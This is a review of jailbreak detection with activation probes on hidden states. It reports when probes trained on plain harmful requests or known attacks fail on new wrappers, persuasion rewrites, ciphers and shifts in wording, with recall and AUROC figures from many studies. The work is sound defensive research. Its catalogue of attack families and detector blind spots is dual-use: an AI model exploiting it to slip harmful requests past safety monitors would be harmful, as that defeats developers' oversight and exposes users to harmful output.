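# How hidden-state jailbreak triggers perform on attack types they were not trained on

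## Triggers, attack families and what counts as unseen

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as a transformation of a plain harmful request, which the model would normally refuse, into a new prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the model's answer fulfils the original request. The attacker usually adds text around the request or recasts it in another form, and this added text or new form is the wrapper. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists invented roles, professional pretexts, formatting demands and task descriptions as kinds of wrapper.

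Some defenses use a trigger, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations while the model processes a prompt. If the trigger fires, the defense changes those activations to push the model towards refusal, which is called steering. Harmless prompts should pass through unaffected. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a trigger of this kind because steering every prompt made models refuse harmless ones too. Developers can only fit a trigger to existing jailbreaks, and attackers keep inventing new ones, so how much protection the defense gives depends on whether the trigger also fires on attacks missing from its training data.

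### Hidden states and the basic trigger

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. A layer starts from the hidden state below it and adds information that the attention mechanism draws from this token and the ones before it, then adds the output of a small neural network. A hidden state can therefore carry information about its own token and everything before it, and only the last token's hidden state can cover the whole prompt. Most of the detectors discussed here read the hidden state at that token.

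"Last token" can mean the last token of the user's message or the last token of the chat template, which adds a few closing tokens after the message. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found in three open models that the last token of the message mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while the last token of the template mainly reflects whether the model is going to refuse. The choice of token can change detection rates a great deal. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Reading the end of the template instead of the end of the message raised detection on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on a set of e-mail prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model processes) from 71% to 29%.

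Let h be the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, and let w be a vector of the same length. The basic trigger computes a score

s = w · h

by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The trigger fires if s is greater than a threshold τ. Only then does the defense steer, replacing h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a vector that points towards refusal and α sets the strength of the push. If s stays at or below τ, h stays as it was. The vectors w and v do separate jobs and need not be the same.

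One way to get w is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones, as Zhao and colleagues do. A more common way is to fit a probe, a small classifier on hidden states. The linear probe in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) adds a constant to w · h and converts the result to a probability. The conversion preserves order, so a cutoff on the probability is equivalent to a cutoff on s. Other triggers replace the weighted sum with a cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of h but not its length.

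An unseen attack can get through because the trigger reduces the thousands of numbers in h to one number, s. The attack may change h a lot without changing s, if the change is at right angles to w. It may also lower s directly, even if the attacker doesn't know that w exists.

### The main attack families

An attack method is a named way of making jailbreak prompts, and an attack family is a group of methods that work on the same principle.

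Optimized suffixes are strings of tokens, often gibberish, that a search algorithm finds and appends to a request. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches using the model's gradients, while SAA (Simple Adaptive Attacks) combines random search with a hand-written template.

Role-play and other templates place the request inside a ready-made text, such as a persona or a fictional scene. Users share many of these templates on social media, and AutoDAN generates new ones with a genetic algorithm.

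Cipher and low-resource-language attacks rewrite the request in a form that safety training covered only lightly, such as Base64, altered spelling, or a language like Zulu.

Many-shot prompts place a long run of examples, in which an assistant complies with bad requests, ahead of the real one.

Rephrasing and decomposition attacks change the wording of the request itself. PAP rewrites it as a persuasive appeal, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it after each failed attempt, and DrAttack splits it into parts that the target model reassembles.

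Xu and colleagues also count multi-turn attacks, which build up to a harmful request over several messages. A trigger that scores each message separately may miss such an attack if no single message looks harmful.

Researchers group attacks into families differently. Xu and colleagues put AutoDAN in the same type as GCG, because both exploit the model's internal signals during the search. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, group AutoDAN with PAIR, because both produce templates, and put GCG elsewhere. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses another scheme with seven families, among them impersonation, persuasion, and encoding and obfuscation. A probe that learned from GCG and then caught AutoDAN has therefore generalized to a new family under Zhang and colleagues' grouping, but not under Xu and colleagues'. Some authors also use "family" for a single method or dataset. Tehabsim,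 Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, report on twelve "families", three of which are PAP prompts written by three different models.

### What a trigger looks for, and what its label says

A trigger can check for harmful content in the request, regardless of the wrapper. It can check for the model's own refusal signal, on the assumption that this signal indicates a problem with the request. Or it can check for signs of a jailbreak, meaning whatever separates a wrapped request from the same request asked plainly. JBShield combines the first and third approaches and fires only when it finds both harm and a jailbreak.

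These choices suggest different weaknesses. Harmful content should carry over best, because a new wrapper still contains a harmful request. This depends on the model decoding the request well enough to represent it. The refusal signal may be faint on successful jailbreaks, because they work by stopping the model from refusing. The marks of a jailbreak seem least likely to carry over. A cipher and a persona have little in common on the surface, so there is no obvious reason for a trigger trained on one to detect the other.

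What a probe looks for in practice depends on the label in its training data. Researchers use at least three, and they disagree on ordinary cases:

| Prompt | "Harmful request" | "Jailbreak attempt" | "Successful jailbreak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request that the model refuses | yes | no | no |
| Wrapped harmful request that the model refuses | yes | yes | no |
| Wrapped harmful request that the model answers | yes | yes | yes |
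| Harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper | no | depends on the definition | no |

The last two labels often differ because most jailbreak attempts fail. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict success. The median method succeeded on 2% of prompts with Llama 3.2 3B and on 26% with a Mistral model, the most vulnerable of the five they tested. On a hundred prompts from the median method with the Llama model, a perfect probe for attempts would fire on all hundred, while a perfect probe for success would fire on about two. Both probes would be correct, so a difference between their scores doesn't mean that one is faulty.

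Some benchmarks group several kinds of input under one label. Fomin's "malicious" class covers plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden system information. A detector can score well on that mixture overall and still do poorly on jailbreaks.

### Grades of "unseen"

Papers often say that a detector works on unseen attacks, and the phrase covers tests of very different difficulty.

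The easiest test uses new prompts from an attack method already seen in training. Kirch and colleagues do this in their first experiment, training on 80% of the prompts and testing on the other 20%, with every attack method in both sets. A slightly harder test keeps the attack method but changes the harmful goals. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does this by testing on goals that were absent from calibration. A large test set can still lack variety. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the SAA prompts in a public release all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so they built a new set with 850 distinct requests to check whether results on SAA held more generally.

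The next test uses a new dataset of plain harmful requests, with no wrapper but with different authors, topics and phrasing. A probe can fail even this test because it has learned the style of its training sets.

A new method in a known family is harder still, such as a second suffix attack after training on GCG. A new family is the hardest, such as ciphers when the training data held only suffixes and personas. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trains on two attack families from a benchmark for models that accept images, and tests only on a third.

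Two procedures apply these grades. A held-out attack test excludes an attack method or family from both training and threshold setting, then measures detection on it. Excluding it from threshold setting matters as much as excluding it from training, because a detector whose threshold was tuned on the new attack has already used data from that attack. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, Fomin's probe scored an AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below) of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and test data, and 0.912 under LODO.

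LODO tests and held-out attack tests can leave out different things. A LODO test can leave out one collection of persona prompts while a similar collection stays in training, so the detector has already seen that attack family. A held-out attack test can apply a new attack method to requests from the same source as the training prompts. Kirch and colleagues, for example, leave out one method at a time, but they made the prompts for all their methods from the same 300 requests. In all of these tests, the attacks come from people who were not trying to beat the detector being tested.

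### Measuring a trigger

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this also limits it, since a trigger cannot run without one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of attacks that score above a threshold τ, where τ is set so that a chosen share of benign prompts, say 1%, scores above it.

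AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate can differ greatly for the same trigger. Suppose that scores on benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attack scores are also normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 3 for a known attack family and 1.2 for a new one. The difference between a random attack score and a random benign score is then normal with mean d (the attack family's mean) and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold t is 2.33 for 1% false positives and 1.64 for 5%, and recall is Φ(d − t).

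| Attack family | Mean score | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| New | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

At the 1% threshold, the trigger misses about seven in eight of the new attacks, although its AUROC of 0.80 makes it look weakened but still effective.

A detector's recall at a low false-positive rate can be far lower than its AUROC suggests. One detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states, layer by layer, with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama 3 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA. If benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would give a recall of about 0.63 at 5% false positives, but the measured recall was 0.002. On Llama 2 7B, recall on SAA rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive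 rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so about 89% of the attack scores were just below the stricter threshold.

Triggers need low false-positive rates because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a trigger with 75% recall and 1% false positives fires on about 75 attacks and 999 harmless prompts in every 100,000. The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then ran it on prompts from real chatbot users. The actual rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

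Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. It reflects both the model and its defenses, so it can be lower or higher than a trigger's recall would suggest. A trigger may miss an attack that the model refuses anyway, or catch one that the steering then fails to stop. ASR also depends on the judge. Kirch and colleagues used HarmBench's automatic grader and found that it agreed well with human raters. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that HarmBench's grader had marked as harmful, only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore treat their recall figures as a count of attack prompts detected and make no claim about how much harm the detectors would have prevented.

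## Triggers that look for harmful content

Developers can build a harm trigger without collecting any jailbreaks. They train a probe to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then run it on every prompt. Every attack family, including future ones, is equally new to the probe, but the harmful request inside the attack is still the kind it was trained on.

The approach works only if the model still represents the harm under the wrapper, at the token where the probe reads. Suppose that h is the hidden state for a plain harmful request and h + δ is the hidden state for the same request in a wrapper. The wrapped prompt scores

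w · (h + δ) = w · h + w · δ

The wrapper therefore changes the score by w · δ. The trigger misses the prompt if the score drops by more than w · h − τ, the margin by which the plain request cleared the threshold. Researchers can measure this drop for existing attacks, but a new attack could cause a large one.

### The harmfulness direction

The simplest way to find w is to subtract one average hidden state from the other, which gives the difference of means:

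v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The vector v_harm is the average hidden state of harmful requests minus that of harmless requests, both taken at the same layer and token. Dividing v_harm by its length gives w. With this w, the average harmful request scores higher than the average harmless one by the length of v_harm. If both groups spread equally in all directions around their averages, Fisher's linear discriminant (a standard method for separating two groups) would choose the same direction. Real hidden states don't spread so evenly, so a better direction often exists nearby.

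Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harmfulness directions in 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base version, a version tuned to follow instructions, and an "abliterated" version, whose weights volunteers had edited to remove the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted the directions on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of direct harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. Llorente-Saguer also removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca's mostly don't, and this difference alone separated the two sets almost perfectly.

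The plain difference of means reached a mean AUROC of 0.975 and a recall of 71% at 1% false positives. A second method started from that direction and adjusted it so that more harmful prompts would score higher than harmless ones. It reached the paper's headline AUROC of 0.982, with a recall of 80%. Even the better method misses a fifth of harmful requests that nobody has tried to disguise.

The directions transferred well to other datasets of plain requests. Against Alpaca, the adjusted direction scored an AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench, neither of which was used to fit it. Against XSTest, a set of harmless prompts worded to look dangerous, the figures were 0.979 and 0.975. The lowest result for any single model was 0.941. Llorente-Saguer used only JailbreakBench's list of 100 bare harmful goals, and none of the test prompts had a jailbreak wrapper. Llorente-Saguer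 did not test adversarial suffixes, multi-turn attacks or other languages, and expects the method to be most fragile there.

Detection AUROC in the abliterated models stayed within 0.003 of that in their instruction-tuned counterparts. A harm trigger can therefore work in a model that has largely lost the ability to refuse. This is encouraging for jailbreak detection, because a successful jailbreak puts a model in roughly that state.

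The direction depends on how the probe reads the prompt. Llorente-Saguer's main method was max pooling, which takes the largest value of each hidden-state dimension across all tokens. Reading only the last token of the chat template gave a direction about 73° from the pooled one, and removing the last-token direction barely affected detection by pooling. On the four instruction-tuned models, the last-token reading did better, with 91% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The two readings use different harm signals, so a wrapper could suppress one and leave the other intact.

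Further training can also move the direction. In the Gemma 3 family, a direction fitted on the base model had a recall of 18% on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 75% for one fitted on that version. Developers would have to refit a trigger like this after retraining the model.

### Does the harm signal survive a jailbreak?

Zhao and colleagues separated harm, measured at the last token of the message, from refusal, measured at the last token of the template, by studying harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. For each prompt, they checked whether the hidden state was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for accepted harmless ones. Answered harmful requests were closer to the harmful average at the end of the message and closer to the harmless average at the end of the template. Refused harmless requests showed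 the reverse.

A steering experiment supported the distinction between the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. When they pushed the hidden states of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction, the model switched to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, the answer mostly stayed "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changes how the model rates the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it use the words of a refusal.

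Zhao and colleagues then scored jailbreak prompts for harm:

Δ_harm = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

In this formula, h is the hidden state at the last token of the message, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful average. A matching score for refusal, Δ_refuse, uses the hidden state at the last token of the template and the averages for refused and accepted requests.

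Jailbreaks that used GCG suffixes or ready-made templates generally had negative refusal scores, but some still had high harm scores. Persuasion attacks sometimes made both scores negative. This is likely because suffixes and templates leave the original request in the prompt, while persuasion rewrites it in milder terms.

*JailbreakLens* (2024), an earlier paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion: the core mechanism of jailbreaks is making harmful prompts look harmless to the model, and methods differ in how well they do this in the last ten or so layers. Part of its evidence comes from the position where the model is about to generate its first word. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this position mostly reflects the decision to refuse or comply, so a jailbreak could look harmless there simply because the model is going to answer it. That would explain some of the disagreement,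 but not the persuasion attacks, which also lowered the harm score at the position Zhao and colleagues prefer.

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector, Latent Guard, which fires when Δ_harm is above zero. They computed its averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, none of them jailbreaks, and tested it on jailbreaks that had already succeeded against each model. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of these jailbreaks that each detector caught.

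| Model under attack | Detector | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 |

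Latent Guard transferred almost completely to suffix attacks. Persuasion attacks were harder, as expected from the harm scores, though Latent Guard still did far better on them than Llama Guard 3. The harm scores don't explain the template result for Qwen2, where Latent Guard missed nearly half of the attacks even though the templates contain the request itself. It caught every template attack on the two Llama models. Evidently, a harm trigger can transfer well to an attack family on one model and poorly to the same family on another.

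Latent Guard's false alarm rate also varied by model. On XSTest prompts that the model had refused, it was 21.5% with Llama 3, 8.4% with Qwen2 and zero with Llama 2. Llorente-Saguer later ran Latent Guard on plain requests and measured an AUROC of 0.959. Recall was 58% at 1% false positives, so at a strict threshold it would miss many undisguised harmful requests too.

A similar pattern appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions of an answer instead of writing it strictly from left to right. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that a linear harm probe on the prompt did well on plain HarmBench requests and on PAIR rewrites. The probe still missed some harmful requests, so the paper adds a second detector that uses the hidden states at the positions where the answer will go. The paper's other test attacks included one that nests the request inside an innocent-looking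 task.

A harm trigger can also miss whole kinds of harm that are absent from its training data. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories much more than refusal directions do. On Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, against 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Latent Guard also did badly on two moderation datasets from outside its training domain. On ToxicChat, it caught 34% of unsafe prompts with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it caught 73%, but it also flagged about 65% of the safe ones. On an OpenAI moderation set, Qwen2's detection of sexual content rose from 21.5% to 94.1% after the researchers added around 50 examples from that category, so covering a new kind of harm takes few examples once somebody knows about it. A jailbreak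 test that uses only familiar kinds of harmful requests won't reveal the gap.

### From plain requests to wrapped ones

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, ran the most direct test of whether a harm probe works on attack types it was not trained on, by scoring the same requests with and without a jailbreak wrapper. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a defense in which a probe reads the hidden state at the final token of the prompt. If the probe fires, SafeSwitch activates a refusal head, a component that steers the answer towards refusal.

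Doda used the published SafeSwitch probe for Llama 3.1 8B and trained matching probes for Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. All three were trained only on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. Doda held out test requests from SorryBench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and wrapped them in jailbreak templates from HarmBench, making 900 wrapped prompts per model. All figures are percentages at the probe's default threshold of 0.5.

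| Model | Recall on plain requests | Recall on wrapped requests | Drop in recall (points) | False alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 7.7 | 32.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 31.4 | 36.0 |

Wrapping the requests raised the miss rate from about 5% to between 13% and 36%. Since the underlying requests were the same, unfamiliar topics can't explain the increase. The probes also caught at least 96% of plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so a change of dataset alone doesn't make them fail. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed requests, but the probes already fire on a quarter to a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

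A larger probe doesn't solve the problem when the training data contain only plain requests. The probe first compresses the hidden state to 64 numbers, which may lose the relevant signal. When Doda widened this to 1,024, recall on wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% for Llama, hardly moved for Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% for OLMo.

Doda then looked at the geometry. A probe that compresses to 64 numbers responds only to changes within a 64-dimensional slice of the hidden-state space. For any direction d, the share of its squared length inside the slice is

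E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Π projects a vector onto the slice. For the harmfulness direction, E was between 9.0% and 12.6% on the three models. For the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak, it was between 2.4% and 3.5%. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would score about 1.6%. The missed jailbreaks do differ from harmless prompts, but mostly in ways that the probe can't register.

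Within the slice, the direction that separates caught from missed jailbreaks aligned closely with the plain harmfulness direction (cosine similarity 0.68 to 0.78). Doda concludes that the probe uses a kind of shortcut, catching a jailbreak if its final hidden state still resembles that of a plain harmful request and missing it if the wrapper has moved the state away. Some of this alignment is automatic, since the probe's own score decides which jailbreaks count as caught. The small overlap between the probe's slice and the missed jailbreaks is better evidence for the shortcut.

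The signal may still be present earlier in the prompt. Doda ran the same probes at every token and searched the missed jailbreaks for the exact text of the original request. It appeared in 87 of 250 misses for Llama, 65 of 118 for Mistral and 127 of 328 for OLMo. In all of these, the probe's highest score within the request was above the threshold, although its score at the final token was below it. On Llama, these two scores averaged 0.998 and 0.174.

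Harmless prompts also produce high scores on at least one token. When Doda took the highest score over all tokens, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. A high score inside the request is therefore weak evidence that the model has represented harm there.

Another of Doda's experiments gives better support. Doda reduced each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as moving between a few underlying states. One learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. A new prompt with T tokens gets the score

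s = (1/T) [log p_harm − log p_benign]

so a high score means that the whole sequence of hidden states looks more like a harmful prompt than a harmless one. This detector caught between 97.0% and 98.1% of the wrapped requests, and its false alarms on XSTest were between 6.0% and 15.0%. It recovered about nine in ten of the jailbreaks that the final-token probes had missed, still without any jailbreaks in training.

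Doda presents this as a diagnostic, not a finished defense. The test lacks an important control, harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so it's hard to tell whether the detector responds to the harm or to the template. Prompt length may also contribute. Length had a weak to moderate correlation with the score within each test set, up to 0.48, and wrapped requests are usually much longer than XSTest prompts.

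Zhao and colleagues' work suggests another reason for the final-token misses, one that Doda didn't test. Models refuse most plain harmful requests, so harm and refusal mostly occur together in the training data. A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore learn to detect refusal instead of harm, and miss jailbreaks because they suppress refusal. If so, moving the probe to the end of the user's message might recover some misses without a more complicated detector.

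### Ciphers

Most wrappers leave the harmful request in readable language somewhere in the prompt, but a cipher does not. A harm probe can then succeed only if the model has decoded the text by the time the probe runs. If the model can't decode the text, a missed prompt does little damage, because the model can't answer the hidden request either. A miss is risky when the model decodes the request while writing its answer, after the trigger has already failed to fire.

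Decoding ability varies a great deal between models and ciphers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, a simple letter substitution, and that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64. Two larger Qwen2.5 models answered about a fifth of Base64 requests with some harmful content. Results for one model and cipher are therefore a poor guide to results for another.

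*Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports the clearest evidence that probe performance on ciphered prompts depends on whether the model can decode them. Probes trained on plain text had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.46 on ciphered prompts that the model couldn't decode, and between 0.97 and 0.99 once the model had learned the cipher. The model changed while the task stayed the same, so prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The result supports using harm triggers on ciphers that the model decodes fluently, but doesn't show how well they work on ciphers that a model decodes only slowly or partly.

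A trigger can also learn from encoded text directly. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a harm classifier on internal representations that reached an accuracy of 88.3% in widely used languages, 85.6% in low-resource languages and 73.1% on ciphers. Llama Guard 3 reached 24.7% on the same ciphers. The paper lists 12 of its 20 ciphers for testing and leaves eight others, but most in both groups are Caesar ciphers that differ only in how far they shift the alphabet. The cipher result is therefore closer to a test on new ciphers from a known family than to a test on a new family. Accuracy fell much less on low-resource languages, which makes sense if the model can read them.

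It is difficult to test whether a probe fitted on plain text also works on encoded prompts. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fitted harm probes inside two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests on matching topics. They then applied the probes, without refitting, to the same requests under 19 encodings. An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes detected harm under 17 encodings in one classifier and 12 in the other.

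Most of these results failed further checks. Harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and encoding preserved the difference, so a probe could score well by measuring length. After the researchers controlled for length, six encodings remained for one classifier and seven for the other. They then required each result to beat the probe's score on encodings that the classifier's base model couldn't decode at all, which left four encodings for each classifier. The discarded results included the largest one from the first analysis, in which a classifier seemed to recognize harm in a cipher that its base model couldn't read.

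Training data also leaked into the test data. The probes were trained on plain versions of the prompts that they later scored in encoded form, so they could recognize a prompt without detecting harm in it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore tested on requests that the probe had never seen in plain form. One encoding, ordinary text with invisible characters between the letters, still gave a clear result in both classifiers. The probe detected harm that the classifier had missed in 8% of harmful prompts for one classifier and 7% for the other. If the test had included requests the probe had already seen, the figures would have been 17% and 23%.

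The researchers report the outcome for real ciphers as "unmeasured". Their linear probe found no signal beyond what length could explain, but the classifier might still have held the decoded content in a form that a linear probe can't read. The study also covers only dedicated safety classifiers, and a chat model might decode more.

A cipher test also needs harmless requests in the same cipher, because otherwise a trigger that fires on anything encoded will look perfect. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models' refusals, though it did not test a probe. Its encoded requests replaced letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, inside a template that announced the encoding. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both harmful and harmless encoded requests, compared with 92% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests in plain text. Qwen2.5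 7B refused 91% of harmful and 30% of harmless encoded requests. Both models would look safe on a benchmark of harmful prompts alone, but only Qwen was still responding much to the content.

The loss also depended on the encoding. When requests were written in mathematical bold characters, Llama refused 59% of harmful ones and 41% of harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tried to explain the shrinking gap with probes on the models' internals, but withdrew that analysis after finding that it failed.

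## When a probe learns wording instead of harm

People usually collect harmful and harmless prompts separately, so the two sets differ in more than harm. Llorente-Saguer had to strip final punctuation for this reason, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues had to control for length. The sets can also differ in sentence form, vocabulary and topic. A probe gives weight to every difference that helps separate its training sets, and the labels don't distinguish harm from the other differences.

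A small example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go. Suppose that a hidden state contains only two numbers. One, x_harm, averages 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The other, x_form, averages 0 for commands and 4 for questions. Both vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless prompt is a command. Fisher's linear discriminant then weights each number by the gap between its two averages:

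s = 2 · x_harm + 4 · x_form

Harmful training prompts score 20 on average and harmless ones score 0, so the threshold is 10, halfway between them. Within each group, the scores have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.

| Prompt | In the training data? | Average score | Share on which the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | yes | 20 | 98.7% |
| Harmless command | yes | 0 | 1.3% |
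| Harmful command | no | 4 | 9.0% |
| Harmless question | no | 16 | 91.0% |

The probe classifies 98.7% of the familiar kinds of prompt correctly, but only 9% of the new ones. The harm signal is still present in the new prompts, and a probe that used x_harm alone, with a threshold of 1, would be right on 84% of prompts in every row. But a developer who compared the two probes on fresh prompts from the training datasets would pick the first, because it scores 98.7% there.

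A trigger that has learned wording instead of harm misses harmful requests phrased in a new way, even without a jailbreak. Those misses may do little damage, because the model will refuse many such requests anyway. A jailbreak wrapper changes the wording much more and also stops the model from refusing. False alarms are a problem with or without jailbreaks, because the defense steers harmless prompts towards refusal.

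### High accuracy on familiar data, low recall on new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure in real models in *False Sense of Security*, which later appeared in *Findings of ACL* 2026. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. It read the hidden state of the prompt's last token at the model's last layer. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset. Accuracy was always above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

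For the transfer test, the researchers trained on Alpaca as the harmless set and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set. They then tested on AdvBench and HarmBench, which are entirely harmful, and on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts. Accuracy on an entirely harmful set is the same thing as recall at the probe's own threshold. After training on BeaverTailsEval, recall was between 10.5% and 30.5% on HarmBench and between 12.1% and 43.4% on AdvBench. ForbiddenQuestions gave much worse results, shown here in percent:

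| Model | False alarms on Dolly | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

In six of the seven models, the probe fired more often on harmless Dolly prompts than on HarmBench's harmful ones. If the probe had simply failed to detect harm, it should fire about equally often on both. Some cue that was correlated with harm in the training data must therefore be more common in Dolly than in HarmBench.

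The probes may well have learned sentence form instead of harm. PyRIT, a toolkit for testing the safety of AI models, includes the ForbiddenQuestions set and describes it as 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 scenarios. Sample rows on the dataset site Hugging Face begin with "How can I" or "Can you". Most entries in Alpaca, an instruction-following set, are commands. AdvBench also consists of commands, while Dolly contains many ordinary questions. A probe that had learned to fire on questions would miss AdvBench and raise false alarms on Dolly, much as these probes did.

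The choice of token may have strengthened the cue. Wang and colleagues feed the probe the hidden state of the prompt's last token. If no chat template followed the prompt, that token would usually be a question mark for ForbiddenQuestions and something else for Alpaca, so the probe could separate the two sets by punctuation alone.

The researchers could have checked this with the two sets of harmless questions in their collection, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, but the harmless half of the training data in the transfer test was always Alpaca. A probe trained on both harmless and harmful questions couldn't have used sentence form to separate them, so its recall on HarmBench would have shown how much of the failure was due to the mismatch in form. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which doesn't show how well the probes ranked prompts. A probe can score 0% on harmful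 prompts while still ranking them above harmless prompts of the same form.

### Changing the harm and keeping the wording

Wang and colleagues ran three further studies to find out what the probes had learned. They began with a much simpler classifier, multinomial naive Bayes, which looks only at how often words and short phrases occur in each class:

s = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)]

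The sum is over every word w in the prompt, or every sequence of two or three words. The classifier doesn't use the language model, yet its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Accuracy of 98% on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a probe relies on vocabulary or has found something deeper, since two classifiers can get the same prompts right for different reasons.

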